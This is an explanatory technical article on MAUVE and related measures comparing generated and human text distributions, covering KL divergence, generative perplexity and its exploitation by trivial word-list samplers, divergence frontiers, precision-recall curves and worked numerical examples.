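# MAUVE and related measures of the gap between generated and human text, and how the embedding model biases them

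## Comparing generated and human text as two distributions

MAUVE scores how closely a collection of machine-generated texts resembles a collection of human-written texts. Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) proposed it in *MAUVE* for open-ended writing such as web pages, news articles and stories. It uses a language model to turn each text into a list of numbers, groups those lists into clusters, and compares how the two collections spread over the clusters. Scores range from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning a closer match. Related measures follow the same general plan but differ in individual steps.

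MAUVE and related measures treat machine writing and human writing as two probability distributions over texts and estimate the distance between them. In practice, both distributions are available only through samples.

### From language model to generator

A language model takes the beginning of a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A token is a word, a fragment of a word, or a punctuation mark. A tokenizer splits text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which has about 50,000 entries for GPT-2, the 2019 OpenAI model that much of this field still relies on. Training adjusts the model so that its probabilities match what people wrote next as closely as possible.

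A decoding method turns a model's next-token probabilities into text by picking one token, appending it, getting new probabilities from the model and repeating. Suppose that after "The cat sat on the" a model gives "mat" a probability of 0.50, "floor" 0.30, "sofa" 0.15 and "moon" 0.05. Greedy decoding always picks "mat". Ancestral sampling draws from these probabilities unchanged, so it picks "moon" 5% of the time. Nucleus sampling with p = 0.9 keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 0.9 (here the first three), rescales their probabilities to sum to one, and draws from those tokens, so "moon" has a probability of zero. Top-k sampling instead keeps a fixed number of top tokens. Temperature sharpens or flattens the probabilities without setting any to zero.

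*MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* (Pillutla, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual reason for altering the model's probabilities during generation. Training teaches the model to continue human text, but during generation it has to continue its own output. Small departures from human writing accumulate as the text gets longer, and the predictions get worse as the text drifts. Cutting off unlikely tokens keeps the output more conservative.

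A model and a decoding method together form a generator, and a generator gives every complete text a definite probability, namely the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it:

$$Q(x) = \prod_t q(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t)$$

A generator is a distribution Q over texts, and generating a text means drawing once from Q. GPT-2 with greedy decoding and GPT-2 with nucleus sampling are two different generators that use the same model. P is the distribution of human text. We have no formula for P, only samples from it, and it always covers a particular kind of human text, such as news or Wikipedia articles.

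### Two ways to miss

Machine translation can be evaluated more simply. A program counts how many words the machine's translation of a sentence shares with a person's. BLEU and ROUGE, which *Reference-Based Analysis of Coherence and Diversity in Open-Ended Text Generation* (2026) lists among the measures of word overlap, work this way. This makes sense because good translations of the same sentence tend to look alike.

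Good continuations of the same opening often have few words in common. In the web-text experiments of Pillutla and colleagues, the generator gets 35 tokens of a page and continues for up to 1,024, so overlap with the one continuation that somebody happened to write is nearly meaningless. Ideally, a measure would capture coherence or creativity, but those are hard to define mathematically. In their 2023 paper, Pillutla and colleagues instead aim for text that could pass for a sample from P, the distribution of human text. This goal is narrower, because text that is better than what people usually write also moves Q, the distribution of generated text, away from P.

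Q can differ from P in two ways. A Type I error is text that Q produces but that is very unlikely under P. The standard example is a generator that repeats the same sentence for half a page. A Type II error is plausible human text that Q fails to produce. Nucleus sampling guarantees some Type II errors because it never selects the least likely tokens, which people sometimes use.

*The Truncation Blind Spot* (Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) ran human fiction, Wikipedia articles and news reports through five open models to measure how often decoding methods exclude the token a human writer chose. Nucleus sampling at p = 0.9 excludes about 8% of human tokens, and top-k sampling with k = 10 excludes about 18%. Decoding rules that drop only tokens below a small probability floor still exclude 4 or 5%. Most human tokens are quite predictable, with a median rank of 1 or 2 in the model's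 list, but the mean rank is between 50 and 155 because writers occasionally choose a word from far down the list.

These percentages are per token, and a single unreachable token gives the whole text a probability of zero. If exclusions occurred independently at a rate of 8%, a generator could reproduce only about 1.5% of 50-token human passages. Garcés Arias and colleagues caution that exclusions can depend on one another, so that figure is only a rough guide. For texts of a thousand tokens, the reachable share is probably still small.

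The two errors trade off. With the smallest version of Grover, a model for news articles, Pillutla and colleagues found that nucleus sampling had a slightly lower Type I error but a higher Type II error than ancestral sampling.

### KL divergence, and why it breaks

KL divergence, after Kullback and Leibler, measures how badly one distribution stands in for another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

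Suppose there are only two texts, A and B, and people write each half the time. If a generator produces A 90% of the time and B 10%, then KL(P‖Q) is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1), which is about 0.51. If B's share falls to 1%, the divergence rises to about 1.61, and at one in a million it is about 6.2. At zero, the divergence is infinite because the second term divides by zero.

With the roles swapped, KL(Q‖P) for the generator that produces only A is ln 2, or about 0.69. It is finite because people also write everything this generator produces. The direction therefore matters, and Pillutla and colleagues use KL(Q‖P) for the Type I error and KL(P‖Q) for the Type II error.

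Truncated decoding usually makes the Type II error infinite. A generator that can never use one rare word and one that can never use half the words in English both get an infinite error, so the error can't be used to compare them. MAUVE avoids this by comparing P and Q with mixtures of the two, which give some probability to everything that either can produce.

The sum is also hard to estimate in practice because it runs over all possible texts. With a 50,000-token vocabulary and 1,024 tokens per text, two samples of a thousand texts each will almost certainly have no text in common. Counting identical texts would therefore give the same distance between two samples of human writing as between human writing and gibberish. Embeddings make it possible to count nearby texts instead. An embedding is a list of numbers, typically hundreds or thousands of them, that a fixed embedding model computes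 from a text. Texts get similar lists if they share features that the model picks up. The choice of embedding model therefore determines which texts count as near each other, and which differences between P and Q can affect the final score.

### Perplexity, forwards and backwards

A simpler candidate measure is perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Held-out perplexity is the model's perplexity on human text that it did not see in training.

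Perplexity is calculated on human text alone, so it can miss bad output. A generator that produces flawless human text half the time and gibberish the other half gives each human text half the probability it should have, which raises the text's negative log-likelihood by ln 2, or 0.69. Over a thousand tokens that is 0.0007 per token, enough to raise a perplexity of 20 only to 20.01, though a reader would notice the gibberish within a page or two. In *Generative Frontiers*, Pynadath, Shi and Zhang (2026) cite older work in which Theis and colleagues argue more generally that likelihood and sample quality can be nearly independent for complicated data. With truncated decoding, a single token in the human text that truncation rules out also makes the generator's perplexity infinite.

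For diffusion language models, held-out perplexity is not even available in exact form. These models start from a masked or noisy sequence and refine many positions in parallel, where an ordinary model goes from left to right. The exact probability of a finished text would require a sum over every route that leads to it. Researchers have therefore turned the calculation around. They generate texts, pass them to a fixed scoring model R (usually GPT-2 Large), and report how predictable the texts are to R. For texts of L tokens, this generative perplexity is

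$$\mathrm{GenPPL}(Q) = \exp\left(\tfrac{1}{L}\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q}[-\log R(x)]\right), \qquad \mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q}[-\log R(x)] = H(Q) + \mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, R)$$

Here H(Q) is the entropy of the generator, which measures how varied its output is and falls to zero when every text is the same. Held-out perplexity splits up in a similar way, but its entropy term is that of the human text, which is the same for every model. Because generative perplexity depends on the generator's own entropy, a generator can improve its score by producing less varied text.

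The best possible score goes to a generator that always produces the text most probable under R, because an average can't be lower than its smallest member. Suppose R gives text A a probability of 0.6 and text B 0.4. A generator that copies R exactly gets an average negative log probability of 0.67 (before the exponential), while a generator that only produces A gets 0.51, which is better because lower scores are better.

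The usual precaution is to also report unigram entropy, which measures how varied the tokens are within each text. This catches a generator that repeats a single word, but it does not make rankings stable. Pynadath and colleagues compared three diffusion models, MDLM, Duo and CANDI, and reversed their order by varying the temperatures between 0.875 and 1.0. They put the resulting differences in entropy at about 0.3. That figure is somewhat low for one of their three settings, where Duo is at 5.07 and MDLM at 5.89 at the smallest sampling budget, while most real text is between 5.2 and 5.7. In the other two settings, the models' entropies are closer together and the rankings still differ.

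For the models in *Rethinking the Roles of Diffusion and Decoding* (2026), 0.1 more unigram entropy goes with about 25% higher generative perplexity. The formula would predict about 11% if unigram entropy were a perfect substitute for H(Q), so it probably isn't one.

Pynadath and colleagues propose running each model at many temperatures, plotting perplexity against entropy, and comparing the whole curves. This clearly improves on comparing single points, but it assumes that unigram entropy ranks generators in the same order as the entropy of whole texts.

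### Word lists that outscore trained models

That assumption is easy to break on purpose. In *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, Franca and Tong (2026) built four samplers that need no training and use only counts of common tokens and phrases.

"Periodic-400" prints the 400 most common tokens of the training corpus in order of frequency and repeats them until it reaches 1,024 tokens, so every text it produces is the same. "Mirror" draws the first half of a text at random from common tokens and then copies it as the second half. "Phrase bank" strings together frequent five-token phrases, and "Top-k IID" draws each token independently from the k most common ones. The table gives their scores on OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages, next to those of two trained diffusion models. Self-BLEU measures how much the texts in a set overlap with each other.

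| Source of text | Generative perplexity (lower is "better") | Unigram entropy | Self-BLEU | MAUVE score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real text | 17.1 | 5.48 | 0.050 | 1.000 |
| Plaid (trained) | 20.7 | 5.32 | 0.051 | 0.896 |
| CoBit-M (trained) | 19.3 | 5.39 | 0.545 | 0.307 |
| Periodic-400 | 19.6 | 5.93 | 1.000 | 0.004 |
| Mirror, 5,000 tokens | 40.8 | 5.20 | 0.053 | 0.006 |
| Phrase bank, 5,000 phrases | 60.7 | 4.63 | 0.276 | 0.010 |
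| Top-k IID, 64 tokens | 99.9 | 3.78 | 0.144 | 0.004 |

Periodic-400 scores 19.6, against 17.1 for real text, and ranks second to CoBit-M among the sixteen generators (twelve trained, four untrained) in Franca and Tong's main OpenWebText comparison. Its unigram entropy is the highest in the benchmark, although its real entropy is zero. Its score is probably low because the scorer, after one pass through the list, can predict the second and third passes almost perfectly. Shorter lists repeat more, which fits the results Franca and Tong got when they varied the length. Other lists, with unigram entropies within the range of trained models, scored between 4.73 and 7.14, far better than real text. On LM1B, a set of shuffled news sentences, a list of 64 tokens scores 29.4, against 56.9 for real text, and beats every trained model they tested.

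MAUVE puts all four samplers at 0.010 or below. (The 1.000 for real text is evidently the reference collection compared with itself, as the other distances in that row are exactly zero. It says nothing about what a second sample of human text would get.)

A trained model, not just a word list, can do well on generative perplexity and unigram entropy but poorly on MAUVE. CoBit-M has the lowest generative perplexity of the twelve trained generators in the comparison and an ordinary unigram entropy, but its texts overlap heavily with one another and its MAUVE score is the worst of the twelve.

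Spearman correlation measures how closely two such rankings agree. For n generators, it equals 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a generator's two ranks. It is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for exactly opposite ones, and near 0 for unrelated ones. For the twelve trained generators, the published scores give a correlation of about 0.06 between generative perplexity and MAUVE, so one ranking is almost no help in predicting the other.

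Franca and Tong point out that any score that rates texts one at a time has the same weakness, because its average is highest when the generator repeats a top-rated text forever. This applies to both AI judges and human raters, however good they are. In their own small human study, which used 35-word openings, two diffusion models ranked above real text, but with only a few dozen comparisons per generator, that order is not reliable. The best argument for measures like MAUVE is that a lack of variety between texts can only be detected by looking at the collection as a whole.

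This supports measures that compare distributions, but a low score still needs interpretation, because MAUVE doesn't separate bad text from far worse text near the bottom of its scale. On LM1B, the trained model LangFlow scores 0.009, hardly above the 0.004 of the repeating word list, though its texts score far better on several of the other distances.

### Who uses these measures

MAUVE was first applied to work on decoding, and it is still used for that. *RankGen* (2022) used it to compare nucleus, top-k and typical sampling, and *Simplifying the Modeling of Arbitrary Conditionals in Natural Language* (2026) uses it to evaluate models that can fill in a text in any order. In the 2026 paper, two small models of the same size score 0.856 and 0.007 when they generate without surrounding context.

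Diffusion language models are now probably the busiest area for MAUVE. *Discrete Stochastic Localization for Non-autoregressive Generation* (2026) uses MAUVE as the main measure on OpenWebText and generative perplexity only as a diagnostic. *Gumbel Distillation for Parallel Text Generation* (2026) keeps generative perplexity as the main measure and adds MAUVE, remarking that tuning the sampling settings cannot "hack" it. That claim is too strong, because sampling settings do change the MAUVE score, which is why decoding researchers use it. *Is Your Diffusion Sampler Actually Correct?* (2026) takes its reference text from a known random process, which allows direct checks of correctness, and uses MAUVE only as background information.

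Scores from different papers are inconsistent. *ELF* (2026) reports 0.831 for its diffusion model, also called ELF, using the embedding model ModernBERT-large. Franca and Tong get 0.862 for another version of ELF, using GPT-2 Large and the first 512 tokens of each text. *Rethinking the Roles of Diffusion and Decoding* also uses GPT-2 Large, but with a 1,024-token window, and puts ELF in a group of systems that score between 0.02 and 0.46. It attributes these scores to an artefact of length: the systems never end a text themselves, and the embedding at the last token reflects whether a document ended or was cut off.

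Researchers often make synthetic text to replace real records that are medical or otherwise private. Many use differential privacy, which guarantees that any single record has only a limited influence on the output. *SynthTextEval* (2025), a toolkit for sensitive domains, includes MAUVE among its quality measures. The survey *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) describes work by Amin and colleagues, who used MAUVE to show that text from one family of private methods represented the original data poorly, and that grouping similar records before generation helped. But synthetic text can match the style and subject of the original and still lose its facts. In *ContinuousBench* (2026), models trained on private synthetic text answered factual questions about the original documents much less accurately than models trained on the non-private version, and the MAUVE scores did not track this difference.

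Benchmarks for detecting machine text use MAUVE to show how hard their examples are, on the theory that machine text close to human text is difficult to spot. *LLMTrace* (Tolstykh, Tsybina and colleagues, 2025) reports scores of 0.1713 for its English collection and 0.1696 for its Russian one, and marks lower scores as closer to human text. Under Pillutla and colleagues' definition, higher scores mean closer text, so 0.17 would mean a large gap. *LLMTrace* took its set of similarity measures from *MultiSocial* (2024), an earlier benchmark of social-media posts, which also marks lower MAUVE scores as closer to human text.

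## The divergence frontier and the MAUVE score

MAUVE compares two histograms. Once every text is assigned to one of k clusters, P and Q are each a list of k shares that add up to one. *SOL* (2026) points out that the number of clusters and the number of texts both affect the result, but the definition of the score takes the histograms as given.

Clustering alone doesn't keep KL(P‖Q) finite, because the divergence is infinite if any cluster contains human texts but no generated ones. MAUVE avoids this by measuring how far P and Q each diverge from mixtures of the two.

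### Comparing with a mixture

For a weight λ between 0 and 1, the mixture is

$$R_\lambda = \lambda P + (1-\lambda)\,Q$$

Drawing a text from this mixture is like tossing a biased coin. With probability λ the text comes from a person, and otherwise it comes from the generator. The mixture gives every text x at least λ times the probability it has under P, so the ratio P(x)/R(x) inside the logarithm can't be larger than 1/λ. The same reasoning works for Q, which gives two upper bounds:

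$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, R_\lambda) \le \ln\frac{1}{\lambda}, \qquad \mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, R_\lambda) \le \ln\frac{1}{1-\lambda}$$

At λ = 0.5, for example, neither divergence can exceed ln 2, or about 0.69.

Pillutla and colleagues call KL(Q‖R) the soft Type I error and KL(P‖R) the soft Type II error. These soft measures distinguish small omissions from large ones. Suppose a generator leaves out some share of human text and reproduces the rest in the right proportions. At λ = 0.5, its soft Type II error is about 0.002 if it leaves out 1% and about 0.144 if it leaves out half. The plain KL divergence is infinite in both cases.

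There is no obviously correct value of λ. As λ rises, the mixture moves towards P, so the soft Type II error shrinks and the soft Type I error grows. MAUVE therefore uses all values. Sweeping λ from 0 to 1 traces a curve of error pairs, the divergence frontier:

$$\mathcal{F}(P,Q) = \{\,(\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, R_\lambda),\ \mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, R_\lambda)) : 0 < \lambda < 1\,\}$$

### From the frontier to an area

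The frontier is awkward to summarise as it stands, because it can run off to infinity at either end. MAUVE first passes both errors through a decreasing exponential with a scaling constant c, which is 5 by default:

$$x(\lambda) = e^{-c\,\mathrm{KL}(Q \| R_\lambda)}, \qquad y(\lambda) = e^{-c\,\mathrm{KL}(P \| R_\lambda)}$$

An error of zero becomes 1 and an infinite error becomes 0, so the curve fits in the unit square. The corners (0, 1) and (1, 0) are added to complete the curve, and the MAUVE score is the area under it. If P and Q are identical, every mixture equals both of them and gives the point (1, 1), so the area is 1. Pillutla and colleagues prove that only identical distributions score 1, and that swapping P and Q doesn't change the score.

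The two ends of the curve are the easiest to interpret. As λ approaches 1, the mixture becomes P. The Type II error vanishes, so y is 1, and x depends only on KL(Q‖P), the plain Type I error. If the generator produces a lot of text that people don't write, this end is far to the left on the top edge of the square. As λ approaches 0, the mixture becomes Q, x is 1, and y depends only on KL(P‖Q). This end is low on the right edge if the generator misses a lot of human text, and at the bottom right corner if it misses some cluster completely.

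The talk slides *Mauve Measuring the Gap Between Neural Text and Human Text* (Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2022) illustrate Type I errors with the text "The time is the time is the time is" and Type II errors with a sentence about visiting Utqiagvik and Nuchalawoyya in Alaska.

In machine learning, KL(P‖Q) is often called forward KL and KL(Q‖P) reverse KL. Both can be recovered from the ends of the curve. In the middle, at λ = 0.5, the average of the two soft errors is the Jensen-Shannon divergence.

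This construction needs only two histograms, so it isn't limited to text. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) applies the same formula to the behaviour of real and simulated users on coding and writing tasks. *Aligning Text-to-Music Evaluation with Human Preferences* (2025) applies it to generated music and reports −ln(MAUVE) so that lower values are better, as with the other distances it studies.

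### A worked example with two clusters

Suppose there are only two clusters. People write texts in both clusters equally often, so P = (0.5, 0.5), but 90% of the generator's texts fall in the first cluster, so Q = (0.9, 0.1).

At λ = 0.5 the mixture is (0.7, 0.3), halfway between the two. The soft errors are

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, R) = 0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.7} + 0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.3} \approx 0.087$$

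$$\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, R) = 0.9 \ln\frac{0.9}{0.7} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.3} \approx 0.116$$

Multiplying by −5 and exponentiating gives x ≈ 0.56 and y ≈ 0.65. The table adds two more mixtures and the two ends.

| λ | Mixture R | KL(Q‖R), Type I | KL(P‖R), Type II | x | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| → 0 | (0.90, 0.10) | 0 | 0.511 | 1 | 0.078 |
| 0.25 | (0.80, 0.20) | 0.037 | 0.223 | 0.832 | 0.328 |
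| 0.50 | (0.70, 0.30) | 0.116 | 0.087 | 0.559 | 0.647 |
| 0.75 | (0.60, 0.40) | 0.226 | 0.020 | 0.323 | 0.903 |
| → 1 | (0.50, 0.50) | 0.368 | 0 | 0.159 | 1 |

The curve runs along the top of the square from x = 0 to x = 0.159, which contributes 0.159 to the area. Joining the remaining points with straight lines gives four trapezoids with areas of about 0.156, 0.183, 0.133 and 0.034. The total is 0.665. This is slightly too low because the curve bulges outwards between the points, and a finer grid of λ values gives 0.67.

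The generator's Type II error (0.511) is larger than its Type I error (0.368) because it produces the second kind of text at a fifth of the human rate but overproduces the first kind by less than a factor of two. The score of 0.67 depends heavily on c and isn't a percentage, so it doesn't mean that 67% of the texts look human.

### What the scaling constant does

With c = 1 instead of 5, the same two histograms score about 0.97. A smaller c moves every point of the curve towards the top right corner, so every score goes up.

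The constant also sets the lowest possible score, which is not zero. The worst case is a generator that shares no cluster with human text. Both soft errors then equal their upper bounds, ln(1/λ) and ln(1/(1 − λ)), so the curve consists of the points ((1 − λ)^c, λ^c). For a whole number c, the area under that curve is

$$\mathrm{MAUVE}_{\min} = \frac{(c!)^2}{(2c)!}$$

For c = 1 the lowest possible score is 1/2, so all generators would score between 0.5 and 1. For c = 5 it is 1/252, or about 0.004. Pillutla and colleagues chose 5 because it gave readable values for both nucleus sampling, which does well, and greedy decoding, which does very badly.

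This minimum explains some of the scores that Franca and Tong got for their untrained samplers. The repeating word list scored 0.004, the lowest possible value at the default setting, so its texts probably shared almost no cluster with the human ones. The minimum also explains why MAUVE can't separate bad text from far worse text. If two generators have no overlap with human text, they get the same score no matter how far away their texts are. Taking the negative logarithm doesn't help, since at c = 5 it can't exceed ln 252, or about 5.5.

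The choice of c usually doesn't affect which of two generators scores higher. Going from c = 5 to c = 20 replaces every point (x, y) with (x⁴, y⁴). This distorts the square in the same way for all generators, so if one curve lies outside another at c = 5, it still does at c = 20 and still has the larger area. In an appendix, Pillutla and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from the fact that this mapping is monotonic: c never changes the order of two generators.

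The choice of c can change which of two generators gets the higher MAUVE score, because their divergence curves can cross. Suppose human text has the distribution P = (0.5, 0.5, 0) over three kinds of text, so people never write the third kind. One generator, with Q = (0.45, 0.45, 0.1), produces the third kind 10% of the time. Another, with Q = (0.77, 0.23, 0), never produces it but overuses the first kind. At c = 5 the second generator scores higher (0.921 against 0.915), but at c = 20 the first does (0.471 against 0.458).

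Curves also cross in practice. With the smallest Grover model, nucleus sampling had the lower error of one type and ancestral sampling had the lower error of the other type, so neither curve can enclose the other. Still, both gaps in the example are small, and reversing the order took a fourfold change in c. The constant matters mostly when comparing scores from two papers that used different values, since those scores are not comparable.

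### Why mixtures give the best trade-off

*Precision-Recall Curves Using Information Divergence Frontiers* (Djolonga, Lucic and colleagues, 2019) gives a better reason for using mixtures than avoiding division by zero. The paper considers how close an arbitrary distribution R can be to P and Q at the same time. R is on the frontier if no other distribution has a smaller divergence from both, a condition economists call Pareto optimality. For the KL divergence, the distributions on the frontier are exactly the mixtures of P and Q.

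The proof that Pillutla and colleagues give is short. For any distribution R and any λ,

$$\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(P \| R) + (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{KL}(Q \| R) = \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(P \| R_\lambda) + (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{KL}(Q \| R_\lambda) + \mathrm{KL}(R_\lambda \| R)$$

The first two terms on the right don't depend on R. The last term is a KL divergence, so it is never negative, and it is zero only when R is the mixture. The mixture therefore has the smallest weighted sum of the two errors. No other R can have a smaller divergence from both P and Q, because its weighted sum would then be smaller too.

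The two-cluster example shows why an R that is not a mixture of P and Q does worse. With P = (0.5, 0.5) and Q = (0.9, 0.1), the distribution R = (0.4, 0.6) is not a mixture because it lies on the far side of P from Q. Its KL(P‖R) is 0.020, the same as for the mixture (0.6, 0.4), but its KL(Q‖R) is 0.551, compared with 0.226 for the mixture.

This property also connects the frontier to generative perplexity. The scoring model in that measure is itself a distribution R over texts. Pillutla and colleagues show that the difference in generative perplexity between human and generated text is

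$$\left|\,e^{H(P) + \mathrm{KL}(P \| R)} - e^{H(Q) + \mathrm{KL}(Q \| R)}\,\right|$$

Apart from the two entropies H, this difference depends on a single pair of divergences. Because R is an outside model, the pair generally does not reach the frontier. Two large errors can also cancel in the subtraction. The MAUVE curve plots the two errors on separate axes, so they cannot cancel there, although the area under the curve still combines them into one number.

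### Origins in image generation

The separate axes were originally proposed because the standard measure for image generators, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), can give the same score to generators with clearly different faults. FID embeds each image with Inception, a network for classifying photographs, fits one bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution to the real embeddings and another to the generated ones, and measures the distance between the two distributions. *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall* (Sajjadi, Bachem and colleagues, 2018) compared two generators of handwritten digits that both had an FID of 49. One drew clean digits but left out some of the ten, while the other drew all ten, but badly. A separate digit classifier was 96.7% confident on average about the first generator's images and 88.6% about the second's.

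Sajjadi and colleagues borrowed two terms from information retrieval. Precision is roughly the share of generated images that could be real, and recall is the share of real images that the generator could have produced. To make this exact, they look for a common part μ of the two distributions. Q has precision α at recall β if both of these decompositions exist:

$$P = \beta\mu + (1-\beta)\,\nu_P, \qquad Q = \alpha\mu + (1-\alpha)\,\nu_Q$$

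Here ν_P is whatever part of the real distribution the generator misses, and ν_Q is whatever it adds. Different choices of μ give different pairs, and the best pairs form a curve that is simple to compute from two histograms:

$$\alpha(\lambda) = \sum_x \min(\lambda P(x),\, Q(x)), \qquad \beta(\lambda) = \frac{\alpha(\lambda)}{\lambda}$$

In this formula λ is a slope that runs from zero to infinity, not a mixture weight. In the two-cluster example, precision and recall are both 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6 when λ = 1.

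*Revisiting Precision and Recall Definition for Generative Model Evaluation* (2019) gives another interpretation of this formula, based on the two error types in statistical testing. Suppose a classifier labels each item as real or generated. Labeling x as generated misclassifies the real items there, which adds λP(x) to the classifier's weighted error. Labeling x as real misclassifies the generated ones, which adds Q(x). The best classifier chooses whichever label adds less error at each x, and its total weighted error is α(λ). A generator has high precision and recall when even the best classifier makes many mistakes.

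Much of the procedure for computing MAUVE was already in the 2018 paper. Sajjadi and colleagues embedded the images with Inception, pooled the real and generated ones, sorted them into 20 clusters with k-means, and compared the two histograms. To test the curves, they used a reference set with five classes of small photographs and built comparison sets with one to ten classes. The sets with four and six classes had similar FIDs but very different curves, because the four-class set lost recall and the six-class set lost precision. They also ran a small test on text, in which removing topics from a collection of sentences lowered recall, as it should.

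Djolonga and colleagues then showed that these curves belong to a larger family. They replaced the KL divergence with the Rényi divergence, which has an adjustable order a:

$$D_a(P \,\|\, Q) = \frac{1}{a-1} \ln \sum_x P(x) \left(\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\right)^{a-1}$$

As a approaches 1, the Rényi divergence of order a approaches the KL divergence. As a goes to infinity, it depends only on the largest ratio P(x)/Q(x). As a approaches 0, it depends only on how much of Q's probability falls where P is nonzero.

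The family also has two branches. In the inclusive branch, R has to cover everything that P or Q produces, and the errors are the divergences of P and Q from R. In the exclusive branch, R has to stay within what both produce, and the errors are the divergences of R from P and Q. Sajjadi and colleagues' curve is the exclusive frontier with a at infinity. Djolonga and colleagues proved this for discrete distributions, and *On the Theoretical Equivalence of Several Trade-Off Curves Assessing Statistical Proximity* (2020) extended the proof to general ones. The MAUVE curve comes from the inclusive frontier with a = 1. The inclusive branch is more practical for generators that truncate, because a mixture of P and Q always covers both, whereas no R can stay within both when they have nothing in common.

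### Other divergences and other summaries

In their 2023 paper, Pillutla and colleagues generalise in a different direction, to f-divergences. These have the form

$$D_f(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x Q(x)\, f\!\left(\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\right)$$

where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0, so that clusters with equal shares in P and Q contribute nothing. The KL divergence uses f(t) = t ln t − t + 1, and the χ² divergence uses f(t) = (t − 1)².

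Two conditions on f keep the frontier well-behaved. First, f(0) must be finite, because the ratio of P to the mixture ranges from 0 to 1/λ and f must stay finite over that range. Second, t·f(1/t) must go to infinity as t goes to 0. This makes the plain divergence infinite when one distribution misses something that the other produces, as with KL, so the frontier can grow without limit towards its ends. The KL and χ² divergences meet both conditions. Total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences, fails the second because it never exceeds 1.

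Each coordinate of such a frontier is itself an f-divergence between P and Q, with the modified function

$$f_\lambda(t) = m\, f(t/m), \qquad m = 1 + \lambda\,(t - 1)$$

This is useful for theory because any result about estimating f-divergences then applies to every point of the curve. It seems to matter less for the rankings, since the variants that Pillutla and colleagues tried on generated text all ranked the generators in the same order.

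The area is also not the only way to boil the curve down to a number. Liu, Pillutla and colleagues (2021), in *Divergence Frontiers for Generative Models*, proposed the frontier integral. It takes a weighted sum of the two soft errors at each λ and averages over all λ, with a factor of 2 in front:

$$\mathrm{FI}(P,Q) = 2\int_0^1 \big[\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(P \| R_\lambda) + (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{KL}(Q \| R_\lambda)\big]\, d\lambda$$

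(Their description in words mixes up the names of the two error types in one place, but the formulas are right.) The weights keep the integral finite. Near λ = 0, where KL(P‖R) can become huge, its weight goes to zero faster than the divergence grows. The result is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap, and the factor of 2 is there to make that maximum exactly 1. Solving the integral gives another f-divergence, with

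$$\tilde f(t) = \frac{t+1}{2} - \frac{t}{t-1}\ln t$$

so computing it from two histograms takes a single sum and no grid of λ values. For the two-cluster example it is about 0.138.

The midpoint summary is simpler still. It uses only λ = 0.5 and averages the two errors there, which for KL gives the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JS). In the example this is (0.087 + 0.116)/2, or about 0.102, out of a maximum of ln 2. JS also gives a lower bound on the MAUVE score, which is the area under the curve. Since the curve only falls from left to right, the rectangle with one corner at the origin and the opposite corner at the curve's λ = 0.5 point fits underneath it. The rectangle's area is exp(−2c·JS), which is 0.56 × 0.65, or about 0.36, in the example.

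In theory, the frontier integral looks like the better summary because it has no scaling constant to choose, its range is actually 0 to 1, and it has a closed formula. The MAUVE area is probably more common simply because it came first and has a convenient software package.

### Two opposite faults with the same score

All three summaries bring back the problem that precision and recall curves were meant to solve. Suppose again that people write two kinds of text equally often and never write a third, so P = (0.5, 0.5, 0). Generator A produces only the first kind, so Q = (1, 0, 0). Everything it writes is plausible, but it misses half of human writing. Generator B produces both human kinds equally often, but half its output is the third kind, so Q = (0.25, 0.25, 0.5). In Sajjadi and colleagues' terms, A reaches a precision of 1 and a recall of at most 0.5, and B the reverse.

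The MAUVE curve distinguishes A from B. A's curve runs from (0.03, 1) to (1, 0), and B's runs from (0, 1) to (1, 0.03). At λ = 0.5, A is at (0.24, 0.49) and B is at (0.49, 0.24). The two curves are mirror images, so the areas under them are equal, and both generators have a MAUVE score of 0.28. The frontier integral (0.307) and the midpoint (0.216) are also the same for both generators, because all three summaries treat the two errors symmetrically.

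Which generator is better depends on the job. A may be adequate for a program that writes one short text per user, while B would be useless half the time. For a synthetic data set that replaces a real one, A is missing half of the data, whereas someone might be able to filter out B's junk afterwards.

One remedy is to report two numbers. Sajjadi and colleagues rejected the usual F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, because it is symmetric as well. They used the weighted version instead:

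$$F_\beta = (1+\beta^2)\,\frac{\text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\beta^2\,\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Setting β = 8 weights recall much more heavily than precision, and β = 1/8 does the opposite. They took the best score along the curve for each β and plotted the pairs for seven types of generative adversarial network and one variational autoencoder, with 100 settings for each. These are two rival designs for image generators. On a data set of clothing images, the autoencoders generally had lower precision than the adversarial networks, higher recall, or both. This supported researchers' long-held view that autoencoders make blurry but varied images.

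Two numbers can still mislead if they come from the extreme ends of a precision and recall curve. Sykes, Simon and colleagues (2025) point out in *A New Perspective on Precision and Recall for Generative Models* that maximum precision and maximum recall both equal 1 whenever the two distributions have the same support, however differently they spread probability over it. The generator in the worked example, with its 90/10 split, would score 1 on both. Sykes and colleagues argue for estimating the entire curve, but note that practitioners have mostly preferred single numbers because they are simple.

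The MAUVE software by Pillutla and colleagues returns every point on the curve along with the score, so plotting the curve takes one line of code. The plot shows whether two generators with similar scores also have similar faults.

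## Estimating the score from samples

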